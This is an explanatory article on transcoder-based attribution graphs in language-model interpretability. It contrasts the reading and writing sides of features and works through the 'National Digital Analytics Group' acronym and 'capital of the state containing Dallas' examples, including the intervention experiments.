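# Input-side and output-side features in transcoder attribution graphs

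## What it means for a feature to read and to write

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's outputs from the numbers inside it. In language models its usual unit of explanation is the feature: something that is inactive on most text and becomes active in the presence of a word, a topic or some other thing that a person can name. The model's own neurons rarely work that way. A single neuron tends to respond to many unrelated things, probably because the model has more concepts to represent than neurons to represent them with. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse dictionary, on the model's internal activations, and treat the units of that dictionary as the features. (Some papers call them latents.)

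An attribution graph connects such features to explain one output. It shows which features were active on a given prompt and how much each contributed to the others and to the next token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) built these graphs from a type of dictionary called a transcoder. Some of the paper's features are named after the text that activates them, such as "digital", and others after the token they make more likely, such as "say DAG". Researchers who work with sparse autoencoders, an older type of dictionary, also divide features into input features and output features. Whether the two divisions are the same depends on what a feature reads and writes, which differs between the two types of dictionary.

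### The residual stream

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, the embedding, and that vector is the start of a running total, the residual stream. There is one stream for each token position. Every layer of the model adds to the stream twice. The attention part brings in information from earlier positions, and the MLP part (a multi-layer perceptron, the standard small neural network) works on each position separately. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write one layer at one position as two additions:

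x_mid = x + attention(x and the streams at earlier positions)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Since each part only adds to the stream, the stream at any depth is the sum of the embedding and everything earlier layers have added. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the stream into one score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary. A higher score means a more probable next token. A normalization step rescales the stream before each attention or MLP part and again before the unembedding.

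A feature reads a direction by taking the inner product of the residual stream with a fixed vector, which gives one number. It writes a direction by adding a multiple of a fixed vector to the stream.

### Three dictionaries with one form

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), transcoders and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) all work in two steps. An encoder matrix turns a vector from the model into a long list of feature activations, nearly all zero. A decoder matrix turns that list into a vector of the original size. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), a paper on an open-source library for making attribution graphs, uses a single formula for all three methods. They differ in the vector that the decoder's output has to match.

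| Dictionary | Feature activations | Result of decoding | Target in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | z = f(W_enc x + b_enc) | x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec | x, the vector that the encoder read |
| Transcoder | z = f(W_enc x + b_enc) | ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec | y = MLP(x), the output of the MLP layer that receives x |
| CLT | z(ℓ) = f(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ)), at each layer ℓ | ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) z(1) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) z(ℓ) | y(ℓ), the MLP output at every layer ℓ |

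The function f produces the zeros. Its simplest form, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The CLT uses a variant, JumpReLU, which replaces every number below a threshold with zero. The list of features is much longer than the vector it describes, often 32 times as long or more, as Hanna and colleagues note.

Each feature has one row of the encoder matrix and one column of the decoder matrix. The row, its encoder vector, is the feature's reading side and determines how strongly the feature activates. The column, its decoder vector, is the writing side. The dictionary multiplies this vector by the feature's activation and adds the product to the output.

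The training loss has a term for accuracy and a term for sparsity. For a transcoder, Dunefsky and colleagues minimize the squared distance between MLP(x) and the transcoder's output, plus a constant λ times the sum of the activations. An SAE's loss is the same except that its target is x instead of MLP(x). For their CLT, Ameisen and colleagues sum the squared errors of all layers and add a penalty of λ·tanh(c·‖decoder‖·activation) for each active feature, where c is another constant and ‖decoder‖ is the length of the feature's concatenated decoder vectors. Because tanh levels off, a very strong activation adds hardly more to the loss than a fairly strong one, so the penalty is close to a count of active features.

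A CLT feature reads at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one, with a separate decoder vector for each. Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs of up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. An average of 88 features were active at each token in the largest CLT for the research model, and 235 in the largest for Haiku.

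The change of target has a large effect on what a feature can be. An SAE is trained to reconstruct its input, so if one of its features detects Texas in the stream, its decoder would naturally write Texas. A transcoder is trained to reproduce what the MLP layer adds, and an MLP layer can respond to Texas by adding something else. The transcoder's loss neither favours nor penalises a decoder vector for resembling the encoder vector. Where an MLP layer strengthens a direction already in the stream, a transcoder feature will read and write the same thing.

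This freedom does not seem to make transcoder features harder to interpret, at least on the reading side. Dunefsky and colleagues took 50 random transcoder features and 50 random SAE features from layer 15 of Pythia-410M, a small open model, shuffled them, and looked for a pattern in the text that activated each one. They found a pattern for 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. But only the encoder determines which text activates a feature, so the comparison did not test the writing side.

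### What an attribution graph contains

Transcoders became the basis for attribution graphs because the influence of an SAE feature before an MLP layer on one after it varies from input to input. That influence passes through thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of an early feature for Polish surnames that activates some later feature on one prompt. A test on that prompt cannot show whether English surnames would have done the same, or whether Polish surnames always do. Ameisen and colleagues note that studying circuits requires decomposing computations, whereas SAEs decompose representations. A transcoder feature stands in for part of the MLP layer's computation, so the link from one feature to a later one at the same position is the inner product of the earlier feature's decoder vector and the later feature's encoder vector. This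 inner product, called a virtual weight, is the same on every prompt.

To make a graph, Ameisen and colleagues first put the CLT in the place of all the model's MLP layers. They call the result a replacement model. By itself it is a rough copy: with the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, its most likely next token agreed with the original's on half of a diverse set of test prompts. For the single prompt under study they then correct it. They add back, as constants, the errors that the CLT made on that prompt, and they freeze two things at the values they had in the original model:

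- the attention patterns, meaning the weights that determine how much each token position takes from each earlier one;
- the normalization denominators, meaning the numbers by which the model divides the stream when it rescales it.

The corrected version is built to give exactly the same activations and scores as the original model on that prompt, so their agreement is not evidence that the two reach the output by the same steps. Researchers test that separately by changing a feature's activation in the original model and measuring the effects.

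With attention patterns and normalization frozen, everything between one feature and the next is linear, and the graph is a record of these linear effects. It has four types of node:

- token embeddings from the prompt;
- active features, with one node for each position at which a feature is active;
- error nodes, which hold the part of each MLP output that the CLT failed to reproduce;
- output nodes for the candidate next tokens. The library of Hanna and colleagues takes the ten most likely tokens, or fewer if fewer cover 95% of the probability.

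An edge runs from an embedding, feature or error node to a later feature or an output node. Its weight is the source's direct effect on the target, which is the source's activation times the match between what the source writes and what the target reads. This match includes what frozen attention carries from one position to another. The weights of the edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation, which the encoder computes before f sets small values to zero. Effects that pass through other features appear as paths of several edges. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so an effect can't be traced back past them.

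Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph to the nodes that most influence the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

Because this method freezes attention patterns, the graph shows what information attention moved between positions but not why attention moved it. Other attribution graphs need not have this limit. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, now lists a tool from the OpenMOSS group that also traces attention.

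### Sides, kinds and neighbours

The words "input" and "output" have three uses in work on these graphs, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

In the first use, "input" and "output" name the two sides of a feature. Ameisen and colleagues, in the appendix that defines the edges, assign "input vectors" and "output vectors" to the nodes of a graph. Every feature has both, with its encoder vector as the input vector and its decoder vectors as the output vectors. "Reading side" and "writing side" are safer names because they leave "input" and "output" free for other uses.

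Researchers can examine each side without running the model on any text. For the reading side, Dunefsky and colleagues multiply the encoder vector by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary to find which tokens would directly activate the feature. They call the result a de-embedding. For one feature in the first layer of GPT2-small, the highest-scoring tokens were oglu, owsky, zyk, chenko and kowski, mostly endings of Polish surnames. For the writing side, multiplying the decoder vector by the unembedding matrix shows the tokens whose logits the feature directly raises or lowers. This direct logit effect excludes any influence the feature has through later layers.

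Researchers also use "input feature" and "output feature" to label kinds of feature. For Ameisen and colleagues, an input feature activates on a specific token or a group of closely related tokens, and is common in early layers. An output feature, or "say X" feature, promotes a specific token or closely related group as the continuation, and is common in late layers. More abstract features, which take more work to name, lie between the two. The label reflects the most useful description of the feature, but every feature both reads and writes, since a "digital" feature that wrote nothing could not affect the answer and a "say DAG" feature that read nothing would never activate.

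A "say X" label can also rest on evidence from the reading side, namely where the feature activates and which tokens tend to follow. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) describes how Neuronpedia labels features automatically. A language model receives, among other things, a list of the tokens that come immediately after those where the feature is most active. If the listed tokens share a pattern, the label is "say" plus that pattern. For one transcoder feature in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, every token in the list was "8", so the label became "say 8". An older method had labeled the feature "citation numbers". The tokens that this feature directly promotes, however, had nothing to do with the number 8. The feature may still raise the score of "8" through later layers, but testing that would require an intervention.

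Steering with SAEs means raising a feature's activation to push the generated text towards a concept, and the literature on it has its own definitions of input and output features. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, define input features as those that mainly capture patterns in the model's input, and output features as those that mainly influence directly which tokens the model generates. They trace the idea of an output feature to 2024 work by Paulo and others, who meant a feature whose effect on the output is easy to explain in natural language. To sort features, Arad and colleagues first list the tokens that a feature's decoder vector promotes through the unembedding. A feature counts as an input feature if these tokens overlap with the ones that activate it, and as an output feature if amplifying it makes the promoted tokens more probable.

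This is close to what Ameisen and colleagues mean, but their test for an input feature also involves what the feature writes. The tokens that activate it must match the tokens that its decoder promotes. A transcoder feature that activated on "digital" and wrote something quite different would fail the test, although readers of an attribution graph would still call it an input feature.

The last use of the terms is in the graph interface. Clicking a node shows two lists, "Input Features" and "Output Features", which Hanna and colleagues describe as the nodes that most affect the selected node and the nodes that it most affects. The headings identify upstream and downstream neighbours, not kinds of feature. For instance, in the graph for a question about the capital of Texas, a "say a capital" feature feeds into a "say Austin" feature. When a user selects "say Austin", "say a capital" can appear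 under "Input Features", although it is an output feature by any definition above.

### Texas, capital, Austin

A toy example with three numbers shows how the two types of dictionary differ. It simplifies a case from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), in which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

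Suppose Texas, capital and Austin are three orthogonal directions of length one in the residual stream. Just before the MLP layer runs, the stream at the final token holds one unit each of Texas and capital. The transcoder for this layer has a feature that reads Texas and capital, has a bias of −1.5, and writes Austin.

| | Texas | capital | Austin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stream before the MLP layer | 1 | 1 | 0 |
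| Encoder vector of the transcoder feature | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Decoder vector of the transcoder feature | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| What the feature writes | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stream after the MLP layer | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The inner product of the stream and the encoder is 1 + 1 = 2. Subtracting 1.5 leaves an activation of 0.5. The feature then adds 0.5 times its decoder vector (0, 0, 2) to the stream, which is one unit of Austin. If the stream had held Texas without capital, the sum would have been 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, ReLU would have set it to zero, and the feature would have added no Austin. Capital without Texas gives the same result, so the feature computes a logical "and" of the two.

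In the ideal case, an SAE trained on the stream after the MLP layer, where the vector is (1, 1, 1), has one feature for each direction, and each feature reads and writes that same direction. All three features are active at 1, and their outputs sum to (1, 1, 1), which reconstructs the vector perfectly.

Both dictionaries describe the prompt correctly. The transcoder has one feature that reads Texas and capital and writes Austin. The SAE has separate features for what the layer read and what it wrote, with nothing connecting them. Interventions show the difference. Removing the Texas direction before the MLP layer changes the stream to (0, 1, 0), because the transcoder feature stays at zero and doesn't write Austin. Switching off the SAE's Texas feature after the layer changes the stream to (0, 1, 1). Austin remains because the layer has already used Texas to compute it.

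Suppose also that the unembedding scores the token "Austin" by the amount of Austin in the stream. Someone who looks at the text that activates the transcoder feature will find questions about the capital of Texas, and may name the feature after them. Someone who looks at its decoder vector will name it "say Austin". Both names are accurate. This problem does not arise in the same form with the idealized SAE, whose Texas feature is about Texas on both sides and whose Austin feature is about Austin on both sides. Calling the first an input feature and the second an output feature sorts whole features into two groups, whereas in a transcoder the same distinction can apply within a single feature.

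The SAE's Austin feature is ambiguous in a different way. It activates whenever Austin is represented in the stream, whether an MLP layer has just written it there as the answer or the word was already in the prompt. The transcoder feature activates only if Texas and capital are both present, so its activity also indicates where the Austin representation came from.

Real SAEs may not be this tidy. If Texas, capital and Austin nearly always occurred together, the sparsity penalty would favour one feature for the mixture over three separate ones. A real stream also has far fewer dimensions than an SAE has features, so the feature directions cannot all be orthogonal. If Texas is (1, 0) in some plane and Oklahoma is (0.6, 0.8), a feature that reads (1, 0) registers 0.6 of Texas when the stream contains only Oklahoma. An encoder vector of (1, −0.75) instead gives 1 for Texas and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0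 for Oklahoma. The decoder vector should still be (1, 0), because that is the direction of Texas in the stream. The encoder and decoder vectors now have a cosine similarity of 0.8 instead of 1, even though the feature both detects and writes Texas, so a difference in angle is weak evidence of a difference in meaning.

The two sides of an SAE feature can differ in meaning as well. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) treat every SAE feature as a pair of vectors, an encoder vector that reads from the stream and a decoder vector that writes into it. They argue that either vector may be interpretable without the other. They find that the two vectors are closely aligned in SAEs for Gemma 2, and that in Llama 3.1 the features that recognize input tokens are at different depths from those that predict output tokens.

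## A made-up acronym: from word detectors to "say DAG"

Ameisen and colleagues introduce attribution graphs with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N". Their 18-layer research model continues it with "DAG" with 99% probability. The organisation does not exist, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the acronym and probably works it out from the words.

The model has to work out all three letters at once, because "DAG" is a single token. (Strictly, the token is "dag". The tokenizer marks capitals with a separate Caps Lock token, so the prompt ends with an opening parenthesis, Caps Lock and "n".) By the time the model finishes processing the "N", information about the D, the A and the G must have reached that position from three different words.

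### Three words, one token

In simplified form, the graph has three main paths:

- "Digital" → "say D" → "say DA" → "say DAG" → the output token
- "Analytics" → "say A" → "say DA" → "say DAG" → the output token
- "Group" → "say G" → "say DAG" → the output token

The word features are active at their words, and the "say" features are active at the "N", where the model makes its prediction. In the paper's labels, an underscore stands for any letter, so "say A" is written "say _A" and "say DA" is written "say DA_".

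Each name stands for a supernode, a group of features that play the same role on this prompt. For example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's initial D matters here, and all three features have positive edges to the same later features.

Two other groups of features at the "N" also raise the score of "dag". One is active inside acronyms, and the other on an N at the start of an acronym. The model needs something like them because it has to produce an acronym in the first place and must not repeat the N. The word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mostly affects where attention goes, which the graph does not explain.

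No feature on these paths turns the word "Digital" into the letter D. That seems to happen on the edge between "Digital" and "say D". An attention head's OV matrix determines what the head copies from a position it attends to. According to the paper, heads copy from the word into a part of the residual stream at the "N", and MLP layers there amplify the result. A "say D" feature would then mostly strengthen what attention has already written, so its reading and writing sides may be nearly as alike as those of a sparse autoencoder feature. "Say DAG" does more, because it combines separate letters into one token.

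### Evidence for the labels

The "digital" label is based on the feature's input side. The feature activates strongly on "digital" and related words such as "digitize", and not on other words.

Evidence from both the input and output sides supports the label "say DAG". Ameisen and colleagues note that the feature activates on several different tokens, and that "dag" comes next in each example. The strongest examples include Aquadag (a conductive coating), the Dutch surname Mesdag and the place name Babadag. None of these is an acronym, and the text before "dag" differs each time, so a label based on the active token alone would make no sense. On the output side, the feature's direct logit effect raises "dag" more than any other token.

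The label is slightly too narrow, however. The ten tokens the feature promotes most also include "dog", "dig" and "weg". The examples in which it is strongly active contain "dag", but many of those in which it is only weakly active contain "weg", as in the Dutch "Spoorweg".

The features in between are harder to name, and the paper's examples use a different mixture of evidence for each:

- One feature activates on the first letter or two of an unfinished acronym after an opening parenthesis, whatever the letters are. Its label is "continuing an acronym", which comes from the reading side.
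- Another activates at the start of acronyms whose second letter is D. Many of the tokens that it directly promotes also have D as their second letter, though some don't. Its label is "say _D".
- A third activates on the first letter of uppercase strings that do not seem to be acronyms, and it most strongly suppresses acronym-like letters. The label, "suppressing acronyms", is tentative and comes mainly from the writing side.

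Direct logit effects become harder to interpret the further a feature is from the last layer. For a feature in the last layer, the direct effect is the whole effect, because nothing later can use what it writes. A feature in layer 1 can affect the output through thousands of later features, and what it writes only has to be useful to them, so it need not resemble any token. The "Analytics" features mostly raise the "dag" logit through "say A", "say DA" and "say DAG", which are in layer 13 or later, so a list of the tokens they directly promote would miss most of what they do.

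Even a clear "say" feature can promote some odd tokens. Ameisen and colleagues mention a "say 15" feature that also promotes "gag", "duty" and "temper". They believe these effects are harmless by-products of packing many features into one stream. When the feature is active, "duty" is very unlikely to be a plausible next word, so a somewhat higher score will not make the model choose it.

The text that follows an activation can also be misleading. In the graph for a different prompt, about Michael Jordan's sport, one feature promotes the names of sports. Its promoted tokens include "lac", which makes sense only as the beginning of "lacrosse". The word that follows an activation is often not a sport, although the name of a sport would usually fit there.

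### The weight of an edge

The formula for an edge's weight follows from the fact that the residual stream is a sum. The target's pre-activation is the inner product of its encoder vector with the stream at its position, so it splits into one term for each contribution to the stream. A source feature contributes its activation times its decoder vector. If source and target are at the same position, that vector reaches the target unchanged. If they are at different positions, an attention head has to carry it, and the head multiplies it by the attention weight and by the OV matrix. With attention and normalization frozen, these are all fixed linear steps. Leaving normalization aside:

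edge weight = a × Σ (decoder vector, carried along a path) · (encoder vector of the target)

Here a is the source's activation, and Σ sums over every path from source to target that goes only through attention heads and the residual stream. For a cross-layer transcoder, the sum also runs over the source's decoder vectors for each layer before the target reads its input.

A made-up example with two directions in the stream shows the arithmetic. The first direction represents the word "digital", and the second represents an initial D.

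- The "digital" feature has an activation of 4 and a decoder vector of (1, 0).
- At the "N", a head gives the position of "Digital" an attention weight of 0.5.
- The head's OV matrix turns (1, 0) into (0, 0.8), so it converts the word into its initial.
- The "say D" feature has an encoder vector of (0, 1).

The path from decoder to encoder has a weight of 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.4, and the edge weight is 4 × 0.4 = 1.6. Suppose "say D" also receives 0.7 from an acronym feature and −0.3 from an error node. Its pre-activation is then 1.6 + 0.7 − 0.3 = 2.0. If its threshold is 1.5, the feature is active at 2.0. Because the edges are linear, halving the strength of "digital" would halve its edge to 0.8 and reduce the pre-activation to 1.2. The threshold is nonlinear, so "say D" would then be inactive rather than just weaker.

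The real graph is less tidy than the three paths suggest. The interface lists dozens of edges into the "say DAG" feature, of which these are some:

| Source | Layer | Edge weight |
|---|---|---|
| "say D" | 11 | +0.068 |
| "say A" | 13 | +0.065 |
| "say DA" | 15 | +0.058 |
| "say G" | 13 | +0.049 |
| Error node at the "N" | 15 | +0.040 |
| "digital" | 1 | +0.032 |
| "n at the start of a word" | 1 | −0.153 |

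The letter features are the largest positive sources, as the labels would suggest, but none dominates. The largest edge is negative and comes from a feature that has no box in the simplified diagram. Some of the input comes from error nodes, which nobody can interpret. Part of the information about "Digital" also bypasses the "say D" features. For one "say DA" feature, the strongest source is a "digital" feature in layer 1, at +0.098, while a "say D" feature in layer 11 contributes +0.054.

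### Interpreting a feature without reading its text

Ameisen and colleagues took the core of this calculation from Dunefsky and colleagues, who had split an attribution into a part that depends on the prompt and a part that does not. For two transcoder features at the same position, the first part is the source's activation and the second is the virtual weight between the features. When an effect passes through an attention head, it is also multiplied by the attention score, which depends on the prompt. In the example above, the 4 and the 0.5 depend on the prompt. The OV matrix and the two feature vectors come from the trained networks and are the same for any text.

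To find out how much one can learn from such connections, Dunefsky and colleagues carried out nine blind case studies on GPT2-small, a 12-layer model. They picked features at random from the transcoder for the ninth layer and tried to work out what activated each one without seeing any example text. They could refer to a prompt only by its number in the dataset and to a token only by its position. They could also compute activations and attributions, and use anything that did not depend on a prompt, including de-embeddings.

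The rules were meant to guard against confirmation bias. A researcher who has already read the examples may look only for connections that fit them, overlook any false explanations the method produces, and so overrate the method.

In one study, the feature was strongly active on token 37 of prompt 5701. Its strongest sources at that token included two first-layer features whose de-embeddings consisted of variants of the semicolon. Token 36 contributed through a feature whose top tokens were years such as 1973 and 1966. Token 35 contributed through a feature that took input from two surname features, one for Eastern European and one for English names. Token 31 contributed through a feature for an opening parenthesis. So the pattern was a parenthesis, some unknown tokens, a surname, a year and a semicolon. A second prompt gave a similar pattern, along with a feature for words like "Retrieved"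 and "Springer".

The researchers guessed that the feature activates on semicolons in citations before they looked at the text. They were right, and the examples included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

First-layer features tend to respond to single tokens, so listing the active ones nearly reveals the prompt, which weakens the test. In six of the studies, Dunefsky and colleagues therefore also barred themselves from using any prompt-dependent information about first-layer features.

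The guess about citations described what activates the feature. In the example that confirmed it, a surname follows the semicolon, so by the criteria used for "say DAG", the feature might also be labeled "say a surname". Checking this would require its decoder vector. Blind analysis can accurately describe what activates a feature without settling whether an output label would also fit.

Dunefsky and colleagues did examine both sides in another case, where GPT2-small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. They plotted de-embeddings and direct logit effects for three transcoder features in one of the last layers. The features responded to start years in a certain range and raised the scores of years after that range.

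Fixed weights can also be misleading when researchers study them without a prompt. Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest virtual weights of a "say a game name" feature and found that many connected it to features with no clear relation to games. Two features can have a large virtual weight between them even if they are never active together, in which case the weight has no effect. When the researchers reweighted the connections by how often the features were active together, many more of them made sense. An attribution graph avoids much of this problem because it includes only features that are active on the prompt.

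### Suppressing "Group"

The graph describes a corrected copy of the model, so Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by changing features in the original model. They set every feature in the "Group" supernode to the negative of its normal activation. If "Group" supplies the G, the model's output should lose the G and keep the other letters.

| Output | Probability after reversing "Group" |
|---|---|
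| ADA | 85% |
| DAM | 4% |
| DAN | 3% |
| DA | 2% |
| DAQ | 1% |
| DAG | 1% |

The probability of "DAG" fell from 99% to 1%, and all the leading alternatives contain "DA". The new top prediction was "ADA", even though it does not start with D. One of the "say DA" features directly promotes "ada" more than any other token, which plausibly explains why "ADA" came first once the G was missing.

The other supernodes behaved broadly as expected. Suppressing the features for a word also suppressed the features for its initial, and "say DA" fell when either "Digital" or "Analytics" was suppressed. But reversing "say A" or "say DA" had only a minor effect on the output, and "say A" needed five times the strength to have a visible effect. Ameisen and colleagues point out that "say A" has only one feature, while "say D" has six, and that it acts on the output through "say DA". The shortcuts from the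 word features would also help explain the weak effect, since they still supply the A when "say A" is suppressed.

These experiments use a procedure called constrained patching, which the cross-layer transcoder makes necessary because its features write to several layers. Simply adding a feature's decoder vector at each layer could count its effect twice. What a feature writes at layer 2 may already cause part of the change at layer 3, and adding the layer 3 vector would then double that part. Constrained patching avoids this in three steps:

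1. Run the model normally and record the output of every MLP layer.
2. Choose a last layer for the intervention and run the model again. Up to that layer, replace each MLP output with the recorded output plus the change in what the feature writes there.
3. After that layer, let the model compute its MLP outputs as usual. Attention patterns stay as they were in the first run throughout.

Inside the chosen range, MLP layers cannot react to the change, because their outputs are already set. Reactions can only start after it.

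Confirming a direct edge with constrained patching is weak evidence, because the patching almost repeats the calculation that defined the edge. An edge from A to B is the linear effect of A's decoder vectors on B's encoder vector, with attention frozen. Constrained patching changes what A writes, keeps attention frozen and measures B. Ameisen and colleagues write that such direct effects are "nearly forced to be confirmed", and that the result is guaranteed when the intervention ends at the layer where B reads. Indirect effects are a better test. If A excites B, B excites C and C raises a token, then suppressing A lowers B "for free", but the model itself has to produce the effects on C and on the token.

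So the drop in "say G" after reversing "Group" is weak evidence, and the change from "DAG" to "ADA" is much stronger. Even that change makes the graph look somewhat better than it should, because for each supernode the researchers chose the range of layers that suppressed the output most. They also often had to reverse features, sometimes at a multiple of their strength, when setting them to zero would have been the more natural test. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism.

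Another experiment tests whether "Analytics" acts through the later "say" features. The researchers suppressed individual "Analytics" features at ten times their strength, starting from layer 1, and varied the layer at which the intervention ended. If the effect depends on "say A", "say DA" and "say DAG", it should weaken once the intervention includes the layers of those features, because they can then no longer react. The interventions did work best when they ended before those layers.

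The copy is a less reliable guide to the original across many layers. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew substantially over further layers. The acronym graph runs from word features in layer 1 to a "say DAG" feature in layer 16, so the separate interventions on it support it better than the method's general accuracy does.

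### Word features that reach the output directly

Each group of word features also has a direct edge to "dag". Attention carries the features' effects to the "N", and the unembedding then maps them to the output with no other feature in between. The "digital" features therefore help produce the output without acting through any "say" feature.

"Dag" may not appear among the tokens that a "digital" feature promotes, even when the feature has a direct edge to the "dag" logit. In the example with two directions, suppose the unembedding scores "dag" by 0.3 times the amount of initial D. The feature's decoder vector is (1, 0), which contains no initial D, so its direct logit effect on "dag", which leaves out attention, is zero. The direct edge includes attention. The head turns (1, 0) into (0, 0.8) on the way to the "N", so the edge is 4 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.48.

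"Digital" is still the right name for the feature, because the word explains when the feature is active far better than any token explains what it writes. But a feature named for its input can still contribute to the output, alongside the "say" features. Arad and colleagues' method for sorting autoencoder features starts from the same kind of token list, so it could also miss an effect that depends on attention in this way.

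## The capital of the state containing Dallas: from "Texas" to "say Austin"

Unlike the acronym prompt, which contains every letter the model needs for its answer, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" contains neither the answer, "Austin", nor the fact that Dallas is in Texas. Lindsey and colleagues used this prompt to test whether Claude 3.5 Haiku works out the state before it answers, or has memorised which city follows similar sentences in its training data. They found evidence of both, with a two-step route through Texas operating alongside a shortcut.

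### Two branches and a shortcut

In simplified form, the graph has these paths to the answer:

- "Dallas" → "Texas" → "say Austin" → the output token
- "capital" → "say a capital" → "say Austin" → the output token
- "Dallas" → "say Austin" → the output token, which is the shortcut

Each name again stands for a supernode. "Dallas" and "capital" are groups of word features, like "digital" in the acronym graph. "Say Austin" promotes a particular token, as "say DAG" does. "Texas" and "say a capital" have no exact counterpart in the acronym graph.

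The "Texas" features are middle features, which here represent an intermediate result that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They are named for what activates them, but they are not input features in Ameisen and colleagues' sense, because those are tied to particular tokens and no token in this prompt means Texas. Features for "Dallas" activate them. They are not output features either, because they mainly help to activate "say Austin", whereas a "say Texas" feature would push the model towards the wrong answer, "Texas".

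The "Texas" features matter on this prompt because later features use the state to select a city. A mention of Dallas is arguably already text about Texas, so calling "Texas" a broad input feature may correctly describe when the features activate, but it leaves out this later use. Two features could respond to the same Texas-related text and still differ in whether their output feeds into "say Austin".

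"Middle" refers to a feature's role in the graph and only loosely indicates its layer. Hanna and colleagues published an annotated graph of the same prompt for Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. Their graph groups six features as "Texas", all active at the word "Dallas" and ranging from layer 4 to layer 20. The word features for "capital" range from layer 1 to layer 15, so the two groups overlap over much of the model. One of the Texas features in layer 20 is also active at "is", the position where the model makes its prediction.

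### Saying a capital and saying Austin

"Say a capital" and "say Austin" are both output features, but "say Austin" is more specific. "Say a capital" promotes the names of capital cities in general and contains no information about which state the question is about. "Say Austin" promotes one of those names and also depends on the state.

The acronym graph had a similar difference between "say _D" and "say DAG". There, the category was defined by spelling, so a researcher can check it by reading the list of promoted tokens. The names of capitals share no spelling pattern, so a researcher has to know that Austin, Sacramento and Atlanta are state capitals to recognise the category. If the list also contained a few large cities that aren't capitals, the label would be in doubt.

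A category feature is also easier to confuse with a topic feature, because text that is about to name a capital is usually about capitals. In their Gemma graph, Hanna and colleagues label the corresponding group "capital cities / say a capital city", which covers both possibilities. Its four features are active at "is", in layers 7, 16, 17 and 21. Another group at the same position has the label "preposition followed by place name", although "is" is not a preposition. A place name is likely to come next here, as in the text the label describes, so an output label such as "say a place name" might suit these features better.

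This example uses invented numbers to show how a category and a state can combine to select one city. Suppose "Texas" adds 1.0 to the pre-activation of "say Austin", "California" adds 1.0 to "say Sacramento", and "say a capital" adds 0.8 to both. Each city feature has a threshold of 1.5. Suppression removes a contribution, and the swap in the last row reverses "Texas" and adds "California". The last column gives what Claude 3.5 Haiku actually did when Lindsey and colleagues made the corresponding change.

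| Change | "say Austin" | "say Sacramento" | Output of Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 0.8 | Austin |
| Suppress "Dallas", and with it "Texas" | 0.8 | 0.8 | Other state capitals |
| Suppress "say a capital" | 1.0 | 0 | Completions that are not capitals |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | −0.2 | 1.8 | Sacramento |

In the second row, neither city feature reaches its threshold. "Say a capital" is still active and raises the scores of capitals directly, so the model still names a capital, but nothing favours Austin. In the third row, the information about Texas is intact, but nothing pushes the model to answer with a capital. The numbers don't include the shortcut, which would add to "say Austin" whenever "Dallas" is active.

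### Suppressing one branch at a time

Lindsey and colleagues reversed each group of features, as in the acronym experiments, and measured the other groups as well as the output. Suppressing "Dallas" lowered "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected. Suppressing "capital" lowered "say a capital" and "say Austin" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. They had fixed the labels and groups before seeing these results, so they could not adjust the groups to fit them.

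Because these experiments also used constrained patching, the effects on the output are again the better evidence, and they fit the labels well. Without "Dallas", the model still names a capital, but of the wrong state, and without "say a capital" it answers with something other than a capital.

The two suppressions separate the branch that carries the state from the branch that carries the kind of answer. Each branch runs from a word in the prompt to "say Austin" and involves both reading and writing, so the suppressions don't prove that the model has a reading stage and a writing stage.

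Separating the stages within a branch is harder. Suppressing "say Austin" is certain to leave "Texas" unchanged, because a later layer cannot affect an earlier one within a single prediction, so that test would not help. The experiment has to change something in the middle of the branch and let the rest of the model change in response.

### Replacing Texas with California

To test a swap of states, Lindsey and colleagues first made a graph for the same question about Oakland. It had the same structure as the Dallas graph, with "California" in place of "Texas" and "say Sacramento" in place of "say Austin". When they then suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California features from the Oakland graph, the model answered "Sacramento".

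The prompt still contained "Dallas", so nothing in the text pointed to California. The later part of the model still used the state the researchers had injected and found its capital. Working out the state and selecting the city are therefore separate steps, at least in the sense that the second can operate on a state the first did not produce. The result also counts against calling the injected features "say California", since the model did not output "California".

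The experiment provides less evidence about how much each route contributes when nobody intervenes. "Dallas" was active throughout and could still have supported "say Austin" through the shortcut. The two-step route outweighed the shortcut, but the researchers set the strength of the change, so the outcome does not measure their normal contributions.

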